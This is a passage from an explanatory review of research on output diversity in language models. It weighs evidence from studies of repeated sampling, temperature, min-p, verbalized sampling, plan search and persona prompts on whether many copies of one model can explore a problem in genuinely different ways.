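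A longer and more personal prompt may help. Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of someone's conversation was enough to make a base model imitate that person, and earlier researchers had used long life stories. The reader who tested GPT-4 at tic-tac-toe likewise expected that simulating AI researchers would require technical texts and examples of reasoning in the prompt, not just a famous name. A laboratory might give a copy one chemist's papers and notebooks, but these would also give it new facts, so any improvement might come from the facts rather than from imitating the chemist.

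A stereotyped imitation of an expert can also be good enough for a search. A model imitating a polymer chemist will suggest some polymers, even if it exaggerates the role by recommending them for every problem.

Gaps in the model's knowledge are harder to get around, because all of its characters share them. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Without newer information, it gives France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. It would presumably give the same answer when playing a sports journalist or an Argentine fan. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C. Any character who mentions the boiling point will get it wrong, even one who is supposed to be a brilliant physicist.

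Characters can still know less than the model does, and each can lack different knowledge. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The model can answer as either of them, so two characters from one model can make different errors. This weakens the objection that all the characters will make the same errors.

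This is less useful than it sounds, because the weights already contain the facts that Bob lacks. If one character knew only about sulphides and another only about polymers, they could correct each other, but a plain prompt might have drawn on both kinds of knowledge from the start. If the weights contain a misconception, both characters are likely to share it, and correcting it may take outside evidence.

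### Differing viewpoints inside one answer

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models already switch between viewpoints while working on a single problem. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote out on 8,262 problems in areas such as mathematics, science and logic. They compared it with the output of ordinary assistants made from the same base models, using another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count events such as changes of viewpoint and disagreements. After they adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely to include a change of viewpoint than the output of its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. For QwQ-32B, the difference was 38 points.

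The judge also divided each text among the voices it detected and assigned each voice a personality and a field of expertise. It found five voices in the text for one chemistry problem, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions and one that recalled similar reactions. The voices in the reasoning models' text differed more from one another in expertise, and in four of the five personality traits, than those in the ordinary assistants' text. Reasoning models go through post-training too, so this is some evidence that post-training doesn't necessarily leave a model with a single voice.

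It is less clear that the voices are different thinkers. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. So the judge is good at counting people when there are several. But one person checking their own sums may write "wait, that can't be right", and the test doesn't show whether the judge would mistake this for a second person.

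Kim and colleagues also tested whether the exchanges lead to better answers. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They varied the strength of this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model question itself, change viewpoint and disagree with itself more often.

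The intervention clearly improved the answers, at least for this model and this game, but it may not have done so by adding viewpoints. It also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per problem, and a model that keeps checking and trying other combinations may do better at Countdown even with only one method. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, the benefit over random non-conversational patterns was only about four percentage points. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed most of the gain from the surprise pattern to a direct effect rather than to checking and similar habits. But "direct" covers everything they didn't measure as one of those habits, so the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of differences in viewpoint.

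In another experiment, they trained a base model with 3 billion weights to play Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. It began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself more often, although neither earned a reward. Before this training, they also fine-tuned some models on solutions written either as conversations between characters or as monologues. Both sets covered the same problems and had correct answers. After 40 steps of training, the model fine-tuned on conversations was right 38% of the time, against 28% for the one fine-tuned on monologues. With a model from another family, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

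The conversational format evidently helped these small models learn. But in the first family, the model with no preliminary fine-tuning eventually caught up with the one fine-tuned on conversations, so the format seems to have sped up learning without raising the final score. The conversations also differed from the monologues in more than one way, since characters who talk to each other naturally ask questions and check each other's work.

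For a laboratory with a hundred copies, the study makes it more plausible that one set of weights can approach a problem from several sides. It also suggests that giving the copies personas, such as sceptic and enthusiast, may add little if each copy already considers opposing views.

Kim and colleagues compared the voices by personality and expertise, but not by whether they used different methods or made different mistakes. The general argument gives good reason to think that one model can write as many people with different opinions and attitudes, but it doesn't show that their methods or mistakes would differ too. Only an experiment can show whether a copy playing a polymer chemist and a copy playing a sulphide chemist would test an electrolyte in different ways, or whether both would overlook the same crack.

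## Experiments on repeated sampling, temperature and rewording

The simplest way to make a hundred copies differ is to give them all the same prompt and rely on random sampling to vary their answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much variety this produces. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested, at a temperature of 1. In 79% of these sets of 50, the average embedding similarity between pairs of answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

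Switching models didn't make the answers much more varied. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues found only one other prominent group, which compared time to a weaver.

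A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret, though, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how high two answers score when they respond to the same prompt with different ideas. They took answers from 43 of the original models and grouped the answers by idea, once with a language model that read the text and once by clustering the embeddings.

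| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

So a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can easily score above 0.7, and the threshold makes the answers look more alike than they are. But this doesn't explain all of the similarity. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The score is also a poor guide to any single pair. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the pair that shares an idea gets the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

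Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. The newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of answers and to a weaver in 13.6%. For the original models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the answers form one very large group with a long tail of rare ideas, rather than two groups.

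To summarise a distribution like this, they use the effective number of ideas, where $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$:

$$N_{\text{ideas}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The score counts five equally common ideas as 5, but as only about 2.2 if one of them has 80% of the answers and the others have 5% each. The time metaphors scored 6.2, but 132 of the answers listed several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the score fell to 1.9 and the river's share rose to 85%. The answers compared time to 37 things in all, 26 of which appeared only in lists. The model can evidently produce many other metaphors, but a copy that gives only one usually gives the river.

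Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the least varied answers from any single model. But the average similarity within a model across all 12 topics was still 0.805, so the original measurement holds for the newer models.

Neither study has an adequate human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a hundred people given the same prompt might do so nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but didn't use it, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a hundred copies are more alike than a hundred people, and anyone who counts copies as researchers is assuming an answer.

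### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether a different prompt gives more varied answers. They wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" and its equivalents for the other topics. In one they added the word "creative", in another they asked for originality without clichés, and in a third they asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. In the fourth they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in the fifth they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Each of the 15 models answered each version 50 times per topic.

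All five versions spread the embeddings out, and the poet prompt spread them the most. Effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of embeddings varies in, rose from 17 to 29 for the average model and from 44 to 120 for all the models pooled. The poet prompt produced answers about a quarter shorter than the plain one, so longer answers can't explain this.

The ideas changed much less than the embeddings, so most of the extra spread appears to have been surface variation. A language model sorted samples of the answers to the plain prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the obvious choice by idea. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 0.48 with the plain prompt to about 0.35 with either of the others. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to at most 3.99, an increase that was not statistically significant.

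The labeller kept an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers in a sample shared it. The share of answers that fitted none of these ideas roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these answers may be muddled versions of the common ideas, and others may be new ideas that only one or two copies had. A laboratory searching for an unusual electrolyte would want the new ideas most, but the labels can't separate them from the muddled ones. The samples also mixed all 15 models, so they don't show how many ideas any one model contributed. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the reworded prompts gave better or worse metaphors.

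Rewording may do less for practical tasks. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the sampling settings or the prompt was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and computer code. In the rewording test, every copy got the same new prompt, so they could all move to the same second choice. Giving each copy a different persona, or optimising a set of personas to differ from one another, might prevent this.

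### What temperature does

The best-known early test of temperature found that it had only a small effect on meaning. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 the prompt "Write a story" and drew 100 stories at each of seven temperatures, from almost 0 up to 2. Even a low temperature changed the wording a lot, but the stories at high temperatures were hardly further in meaning from the model's default story than those at low ones.

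36 people rated some of the stories on five-point scales. Each extra unit of temperature raised the novelty rating by about 0.3 points and lowered the clarity rating by about 0.24 points. Raising the temperature all the way from 0 to 2 would therefore add about 0.6 points of novelty and lose about 0.5 points of clarity. The experiment used only one prompt and a model that is now very old. Its results fit with Renze and Guven's finding, from the same year, that temperature changed which exam problems a model got right but not its average score.

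More recent work finds a clearer rise in variety. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, asked models to improvise with household objects, propose research ideas and write stories. At each point in a solution, they sampled ten candidate next steps, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. This entropy rose with temperature across models. Human judgments of which model had the broader ideas agreed somewhat better with the entropy measure than with embedding similarity.

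However, the grouping rule is strict. Two steps belong together only if each implies the other, so a step that adds one detail counts as a new meaning. On the household-object tasks, most models scored around 2.1. If the logarithms are natural, the highest possible score for ten candidates is about 2.3, so nearly every candidate counted as different, whereas almost everything looks the same under Jiang and colleagues' measure. Tan and colleagues show that a higher temperature changes more than the wording of the next step, but the change may only add a detail rather than introduce a new approach to the problem.

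Chemistry allows a more objective measure of variety. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, for molecules that would be easy to synthesise. Software checked whether each answer described a possible molecule and met the requirement. It also compared the molecules by structure, so differences in wording didn't count as variety. Structural variety rose almost steadily as the temperature went from 0.25 to 1.5. The share of successful molecules held up, and even improved slightly, until about 1.0, but fell at 1.25 and 1.5. It is unclear whether success would start to fall at the same temperature with a stronger model or a harder requirement.

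Success falls at high temperatures because the setting applies to every word, and only a few words in an answer decide its main idea. Suppose that at one deciding word a copy picks a common idea 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. At each of 300 other positions there is one sensible word, and there are 50,000 absurd ones whose raw scores are each 20 points lower. The formula for temperature then gives:

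| Temperature | Chance of the rare idea | Chance of an absurd word at each position | Chance of 300 words with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 97% |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 7.5% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 69% | Almost 0 |

At a temperature of 1.25, the rare idea is two and a half times as likely as before, but four answers in five contain nonsense. The chance of getting the rare idea in an answer without nonsense therefore falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. Each absurd word is extremely unlikely, but there are so many that a higher temperature raises their combined probability far more than it raises the probability of one rare idea. An absurd word also becomes part of the context, so the copy has to continue from it.

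The example makes temperature look more effective than it probably is, because a single word decides the idea. In a real answer, the idea probably depends on many words and on what the model has computed before writing them. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* similarly argues that a model's internal activity settles into a narrow region as it writes, so rules for choosing the next word can't reliably restore variety.

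### Min-p sampling

Operators who want a high temperature usually add a filter to remove absurd words. Min-p sampling is one such filter, and it is stricter when the model is more confident. It removes every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's probability. With the fraction at 0.1, it removes words below 9% when the top word has a probability of 90%, but only words below 2% when the top word has 20%.

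In the example above, at a temperature of 2, each absurd word is less than a ten-thousandth as likely as the sensible one, so the filter removes all of them. The rare idea is just over a tenth as likely as the common one, so it barely passes. The copy would choose it 9% of the time and write no nonsense. (This assumes that the program applies the temperature before the filter; in the opposite order, the filter would remove the rare idea too.) The filter would still remove an idea much rarer than one in a hundred. In theory, then, min-p should increase variety, at least for ideas that are only moderately rare.

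It is less clear that min-p makes answers more varied in practice. Jiang and colleagues tried it with the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature at 2. It reduced extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% had a similarity above 0.8. The answers sampled without min-p had used a temperature of 1, so the higher temperature might explain even this small improvement.

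Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence about sampling methods in general, because nobody has shown that min-p raises variety. In 2025, Schaeffer and two co-authors reanalysed ratings that min-p's developers had collected from people judging the quality and diversity of its output. They objected that the developers had left out a third of the scores, used unsound statistical tests and misdescribed the raters' comments, which favoured an ordinary sampler more often than min-p. The developers then added a second human evaluation, which they believed confirmed the benefit. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed that too and again found no advantage over ordinary or top-p sampling. Schaeffer is a committed critic of min-p, but the scores come from the developers' own studies, so the burden of proof is now on min-p's defenders.

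The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues accept that sampling methods are part of it but want companies to train models for variety, so that users don't have to configure anything. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues never tested whether training would help, and that companies could change the prompt on users' behalf. Customers of the newer models that ignore temperature settings can use only one of these measures, changing the prompt.

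### Asking for several answers at once

The menus of time metaphors suggest another method, which is to ask each copy for more than one answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the prompt asks for, say, five jokes about coffee along with the probability of each. The operator can use all five or pick one at random.

Their case for it starts from how companies post-train models on people's ratings. If raters prefer familiar text, the reward $R$ for an answer $y$ includes a bonus for being typical:

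$$R(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln b(y)$$

Here $u(y)$ is how good the answer really is, $b(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Post-training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off makes the assistant's probability of giving each answer, $p(y)$, proportional to $b(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Putting the biased reward into this gives:

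$$p(y) \propto b(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,u(y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the exponent changes the base model's preference between them. If the exponent is 3 and the base model recommends a sulphide 70% of the time and an equally good polymer 30% of the time, the assistant will recommend the sulphide 93% of the time. To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

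An exponent of 3 has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third. Raising the temperature setting can't simply reverse this, because the setting acts on one word at a time and higher values let in nonsense. Verbalized sampling instead changes the request, for example from one joke to five jokes with probabilities. The most typical response is then a range of jokes rather than the single most typical joke. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states in this way, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

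In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, by embedding similarity. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

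For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities added very little, though they made more difference for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Raising the temperature as well further improved the balance between variety and quality.

Zhang and colleagues also tested one model over the course of its post-training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45%. After training on people's preferences, poems requested one at a time scored 11%, while poems produced with verbalized sampling scored about 30%. So post-training had suppressed a lot of the variety without removing it from the weights, and changing the prompt brought much of it back.

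They also tested whether the variety was useful. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then trained smaller models on the questions. The smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Each set had the same number of questions, so this is fairly good evidence that the prompts changed the content of the questions and not just their wording.

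Later tests suggest that asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers. They measured coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the best possible total. With 50 answers per question from GPT-4o, coverage on open-ended questions was 11.0% for the plain list and 8.7% for the list with probabilities. On simple questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as naming a country in North America, it was 89.8% and 84.3%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues put them, adding probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage on the simple questions from 72% to 79%. But asking for the plain list in an ordinary message gave 89%.

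Liu and colleagues also measured how much lists gain over separate draws. They collected 50 answers per question, in three ways, from a pool of 18 open-weight models. These are the results for a model picked at random for each question:

| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Give two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
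| Give all possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for a list of answers doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality. On another set of questions, listed answers were only about a third as long as answers requested one at a time, and those further down a list tended to be worse. Very long lists may also become repetitive. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods designed for small sets of answers start repeating answers long before someone doing a long search has seen enough.

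Asking for a list makes answers more varied because each answer depends on the ones before it. A copy that has just written "sulphide" has the word in its context and can avoid repeating it. Copies working separately don't have each other's answers in context, so a hundred of them may all write "sulphide". A laboratory could have one copy briefly list a hundred approaches, then give each approach to a different copy to develop in full, which might recover some of the quality that lists lose.

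*SimpleStrat* has a model divide the possible answers to a question into categories, picks a category at random and then asks the model for an answer from it. The random pick replaces the model's own choice, which can be very uneven: when asked to play rock, paper, scissors, a model chose rock 99 times out of 100. On questions with many valid answers, the method found up to five times as many of them. In creative writing it gave about as much variety at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, so the variety must have come almost entirely from the changing prompts.

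### Repeated attempts at problems with checkable answers

When answers can be checked reliably, the useful measure is how many problems at least one copy solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that this number keeps growing over thousands of attempts. On a set of real software bugs, where tests show whether a repair works, one model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250.

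New random draws alone produced this large gain, but 44% of the faults remained after 250 attempts. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of a correct repair on each attempt, practically all of them would have been fixed, so the model must have had almost no chance of repairing many of them.

A model can solve some of these harder problems if it varies its plan. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) developed PlanSearch, in which a model writes several observations about a programming problem, combines them in different ways to form plans, and writes a program from each plan. On a set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4% with one attempt. With 200 attempts, it solved 60.6% by ordinary repeated sampling and 77.0% with PlanSearch.

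Planning takes extra computation, so the two methods didn't use exactly the same amount, but by 200 ordinary attempts, further attempts were adding few new solutions. Wang and colleagues also found that the variety of a model's ideas predicted how much it gained from searching. Of all the experiments on prompts and sampling, this one comes closest to showing that copies can achieve more by approaching a problem in different ways. However, the models are old, and current ones solve most problems of this kind on the first attempt, so searching has less to add.

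When a question has many right answers, repeated attempts can also reach a point where they add few new ones. On Liu and colleagues' simple questions, GPT-4o's plain lists covered 89.8% of the right answers after 50 attempts, 92.8% after 100 and only 94.1% after 1,000. *PRISM* (2026) describes the same tendency in reasoning, where repeated samples follow the same lines of reasoning and seldom reach rarer, better ones. This also limits reinforcement learning, which can only reward what a model tries. The method in *PRISM* trains the model so that an operator can steer it towards different answers.

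A model with a high success rate may still produce the same successes repeatedly. Tao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for molecules that bind to a protein called GSK3β, and used software to predict which ones would. Without examples in the prompt, 3.2% of the molecules passed. With ten known binders in the prompt, 69.8% passed, but only 11.2% passed and were also new and distinct from one another. Larger models had a similar problem. Llama 3 70B met the requirements more often than the 8B version, but on average only 20.5% of its molecules were successful, new and distinct, compared with 55.6% for the smaller model. The smaller model would therefore have been more useful to a laboratory that makes and tests each compound only once.

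## Experiments on persona prompts

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used sets of personas chosen to have little in common, whereas the rewording experiments gave every copy the same new prompt. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that personas can make a model's ideas more varied.

### Choosing personas that lie far apart

Moon and colleagues started with 997 descriptions of invented people, each several paragraphs long. Software turned every description into an embedding, which gave a distance $d$ between any two personas. Their first method selects the five personas whose closest pair is as far apart as possible:

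$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S|=5}\;\min_{\substack{p,\,p'\in S\\ p\neq p'}} d(p,p')$$

Their second method adds new personas to the pool before selecting. A language model rewrites existing personas, using feedback on how far each one is from its nearest neighbour and how crowded its surroundings are. A rewritten persona joins the pool if it is clearly more isolated than the original or is among the more isolated personas. This expanded the pool to 1,869 personas. Among five random personas, the closest pair was 13.7 units apart. The distance was 21.0 for five selected from the original pool and 24.4 for five selected from the expanded pool.

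One evolved persona is a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who grows rare orchids, maps his flower beds on topographic charts and secretly enjoys soap operas. The procedure doesn't use the task as input, so an operator can reuse the same five personas for any question.

The main test was the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork or a tin can. For each of seven objects, Moon and colleagues collected 25 uses from Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model. They took five from each of five personas, or from each of five runs without a persona. They also tried personas written for the task and a stronger prompt that defined what makes a use creative.

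| Prompt | Diversity | Flexibility | Approximate kinds of use | Creativity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.42 | 0.288 | 7 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Plain, random personas | 1.54 | 0.331 | 8 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Plain, evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.431 | 11 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Plain, task-specific personas | 3.46 | 0.561 | 13 | 3.05 | 3.59 |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | 5.15 | 0.503 | 12 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
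| Creativity prompt, evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.580 | 14 | 3.39 | 3.38 |

The evolved personas raised diversity by 78.8%, flexibility by 49.5% and creativity by 13.9% over the plain prompt, and 98.5% of their answers were valid. Random personas raised diversity by only about 9%, flexibility by about 15% and creativity by about 9%.

Flexibility is the most informative of these scores, because people sorted the uses into kinds. It is the number of kinds divided by the number of distinct valid uses. The column of approximate kinds multiplies flexibility by the number of valid uses, assuming that no use appeared twice. By this count, five copies with evolved personas found about four more kinds of use than five plain copies, while five with random personas found only about one more.

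Diversity measures how large a region the embeddings span, so it reflects how far apart the texts are, not how many ideas they contain. As a control, Moon and colleagues gave the model personas in which made-up words replaced the meaningful ones, then deleted those words from the answers. These nonsense personas scored 3.14 on diversity, well above the evolved ones. But only 69% of the uses they produced were valid, which leaves about 7 kinds of use, no more than the plain prompt produced.

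The creativity score comes from another language model and deserves little weight. Moon and colleagues also had people's answers for three of the objects. The judging model gave these an average of 2.07, below the 2.29 it gave to Gemma's list of *common* uses for the same objects.

The human answers also provide the baseline that the experiments on time metaphors lacked. On those three objects, flexibility was 0.284 for the plain prompt, 0.411 for the evolved personas and 0.739 for people. After allowing for invalid answers, five plain copies produced about 7 kinds of use per object, five evolved personas about 10, and five people about 15. Yet people's ideas were the least varied by average embedding distance between two uses, which was 0.195 for the plain prompt, 0.214 for the evolved personas and 0.149 for people.

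Evolved personas closed somewhat less than half of the gap in variety of ideas between copies and people on this task. However, the experiment used a temperature of 0.7, and plain copies might have produced more varied ideas at 1. The reported margins of error cover only repeated runs with the same personas, so another set of evolved personas could do better or worse.

The creativity prompt without any persona and the task-specific personas both found more kinds of use than the evolved personas, although their answers were less useful. Moon and colleagues object that task-specific personas require extra computation for every new task. This is a good objection for a chatbot that answers millions of different questions, but a laboratory with a hundred copies working on one electrolyte could easily supply the extra computation.

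In a second test, the model answered five open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection. Average similarity fell from 0.946 with the plain request to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with evolved ones. The quality rating also fell, from 4.84 out of 5 to 4.43 and then 3.48, but the size of this drop is uncertain because the judge's ratings agreed only weakly with people's. A third test asked for lists of unrelated nouns. With the plain prompt, the model already outscored most people, and evolved personas made almost no difference.

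### Comparing a thousand personas with real people

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They built 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, political ideology, hobbies and physical appearance. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona and compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans.

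Each set of 44 answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues describe the cloud with three measures. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona inside a sphere drawn around them, where each sphere is large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. Uniformity measures whether the points are spread out or clustered, and is about 0.5 for a random scatter and close to 1 for tight clusters. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the points vary in around a typical member of the population.

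The table gives these measures for five of the models, along with the gap in personality between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
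| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the simulated populations form clusters and vary in far fewer directions than people do. Qwen3-4B's personas come close to 80% of the real people, but they have only half the complexity of the real population. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, has the highest complexity, but its personas resemble almost nobody in the survey. Much of its variety is probably noise, because it followed the assigned traits only loosely, and its three introductions as the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas.

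Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas and found that coverage and complexity rose slowly as they added personas and stayed far below the human values. New personas mostly fell into existing clusters.

The models that followed the assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4.1 on this measure. That is a fairer benchmark than the gap of 2 that psychologists, as Xiao and colleagues point out, consider "huge", because the lower figure comes from comparing ordinary groups of people, not people chosen for being high or low on the trait. Every model that ranked its personas nearly as instructed had a gap above 6, so a persona described as outgoing,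 for example, was far more uniformly outgoing than outgoing people are.

In self-introductions, the models also left out much of what the prompt told them. They mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class only 23%. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a persona can act its age without mentioning it. The answers to 131 moral scenarios are more worrying, because personas with different descriptions often made the same judgment. Qwen3-4B used the equivalent of only 1.2 of the five possible answers per scenario, and on 17 scenarios all 1,144 personas gave the same answer.

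### Models trained to play characters

Training a model to play characters lowered its coverage on the personality test. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on characters from literature, had a coverage of 0.16, against 0.47 for the original, and chose the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 in a version that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on characters, and to 0.38 in HER-32B, a role-play model that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

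On the moral scenarios, the same training widened the range of answers. Llama-3.1-8B used the equivalent of 2.99 of the five options, and CoSER-Llama-8B used 4.27. For the Qwen models, the figure rose from 1.83 to 1.95 and then 3.21. Xiao and colleagues conclude that how varied a model's answers are depends on the task, so a single test can be misleading.

The wider range of answers may not reflect more varied moral views, though. A model that picked answers at random would use all five options equally and get the highest possible score. The persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral answers. Xiao and colleagues also had no human answers to these scenarios for comparison. Asking each persona the same questions several times would help separate stable opinions from noise.

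### Why the two results differ

Moon and colleagues compared copies with personas to copies without them, while Xiao and colleagues compared copies with personas to people. Personas can add a lot of variety and still leave the copies far less varied than people. Moon and colleagues' counts of 7, 10 and 15 kinds of use fit both conclusions. Xiao and colleagues didn't test their models without personas, so their results can't show that personas fail to add variety.

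The tasks also differ. A personality test offers five answers per question, so thousands of personas must choose among the same five. An open-ended task lets details from the persona's life appear in the answer. For example, a copy with an orchid grower's persona can propose using a tin can as a planter, which counts as a new kind of use if no other copy suggested it. A biography can supply ideas without changing how the copy reasons. This may be enough for listing uses of a tin can, but a persona's hobbies are unlikely to help a copy find a better electrolyte.

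Moon and colleagues also used only five personas, chosen to lie far apart, so their results don't show what a hundred would add. One of their measurements suggests that adding personas would soon stop helping. By embedding similarity, their original pool of 997 personas was equivalent to only about 10 distinct ones, so a laboratory that gives a hundred copies random personas may get no more benefit than from ten distinct ones. Embeddings are a rough guide, but this fits with Xiao and colleagues' finding that larger samples kept falling into the same clusters.

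Two other studies suggest that an operator should ask many personas for a few ideas each, instead of asking a few personas for many. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used ten personas to generate story plots for human writers. Each persona's plots resembled one another but differed enough from the other personas' plots to keep the writers' stories varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counted categories of ideas and also found that personas increased variety between simulated participants. But a copy playing an ordinary person stuck more to one line of thought than a copy with no persona. Its number of new categories grew with a slope of 0.875 as it listed more ideas, against 1.023 without a persona. Personas described as creative didn't have this effect.

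Neither of the two main studies included the strongest models. Moon and colleagues generated all their answers with a single model with 31 billion parameters, and most of Xiao and colleagues' models were that size or smaller.

### Expert personas and accuracy

Operators often use personas for a different purpose, to get better answers by telling the model it is an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested this on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

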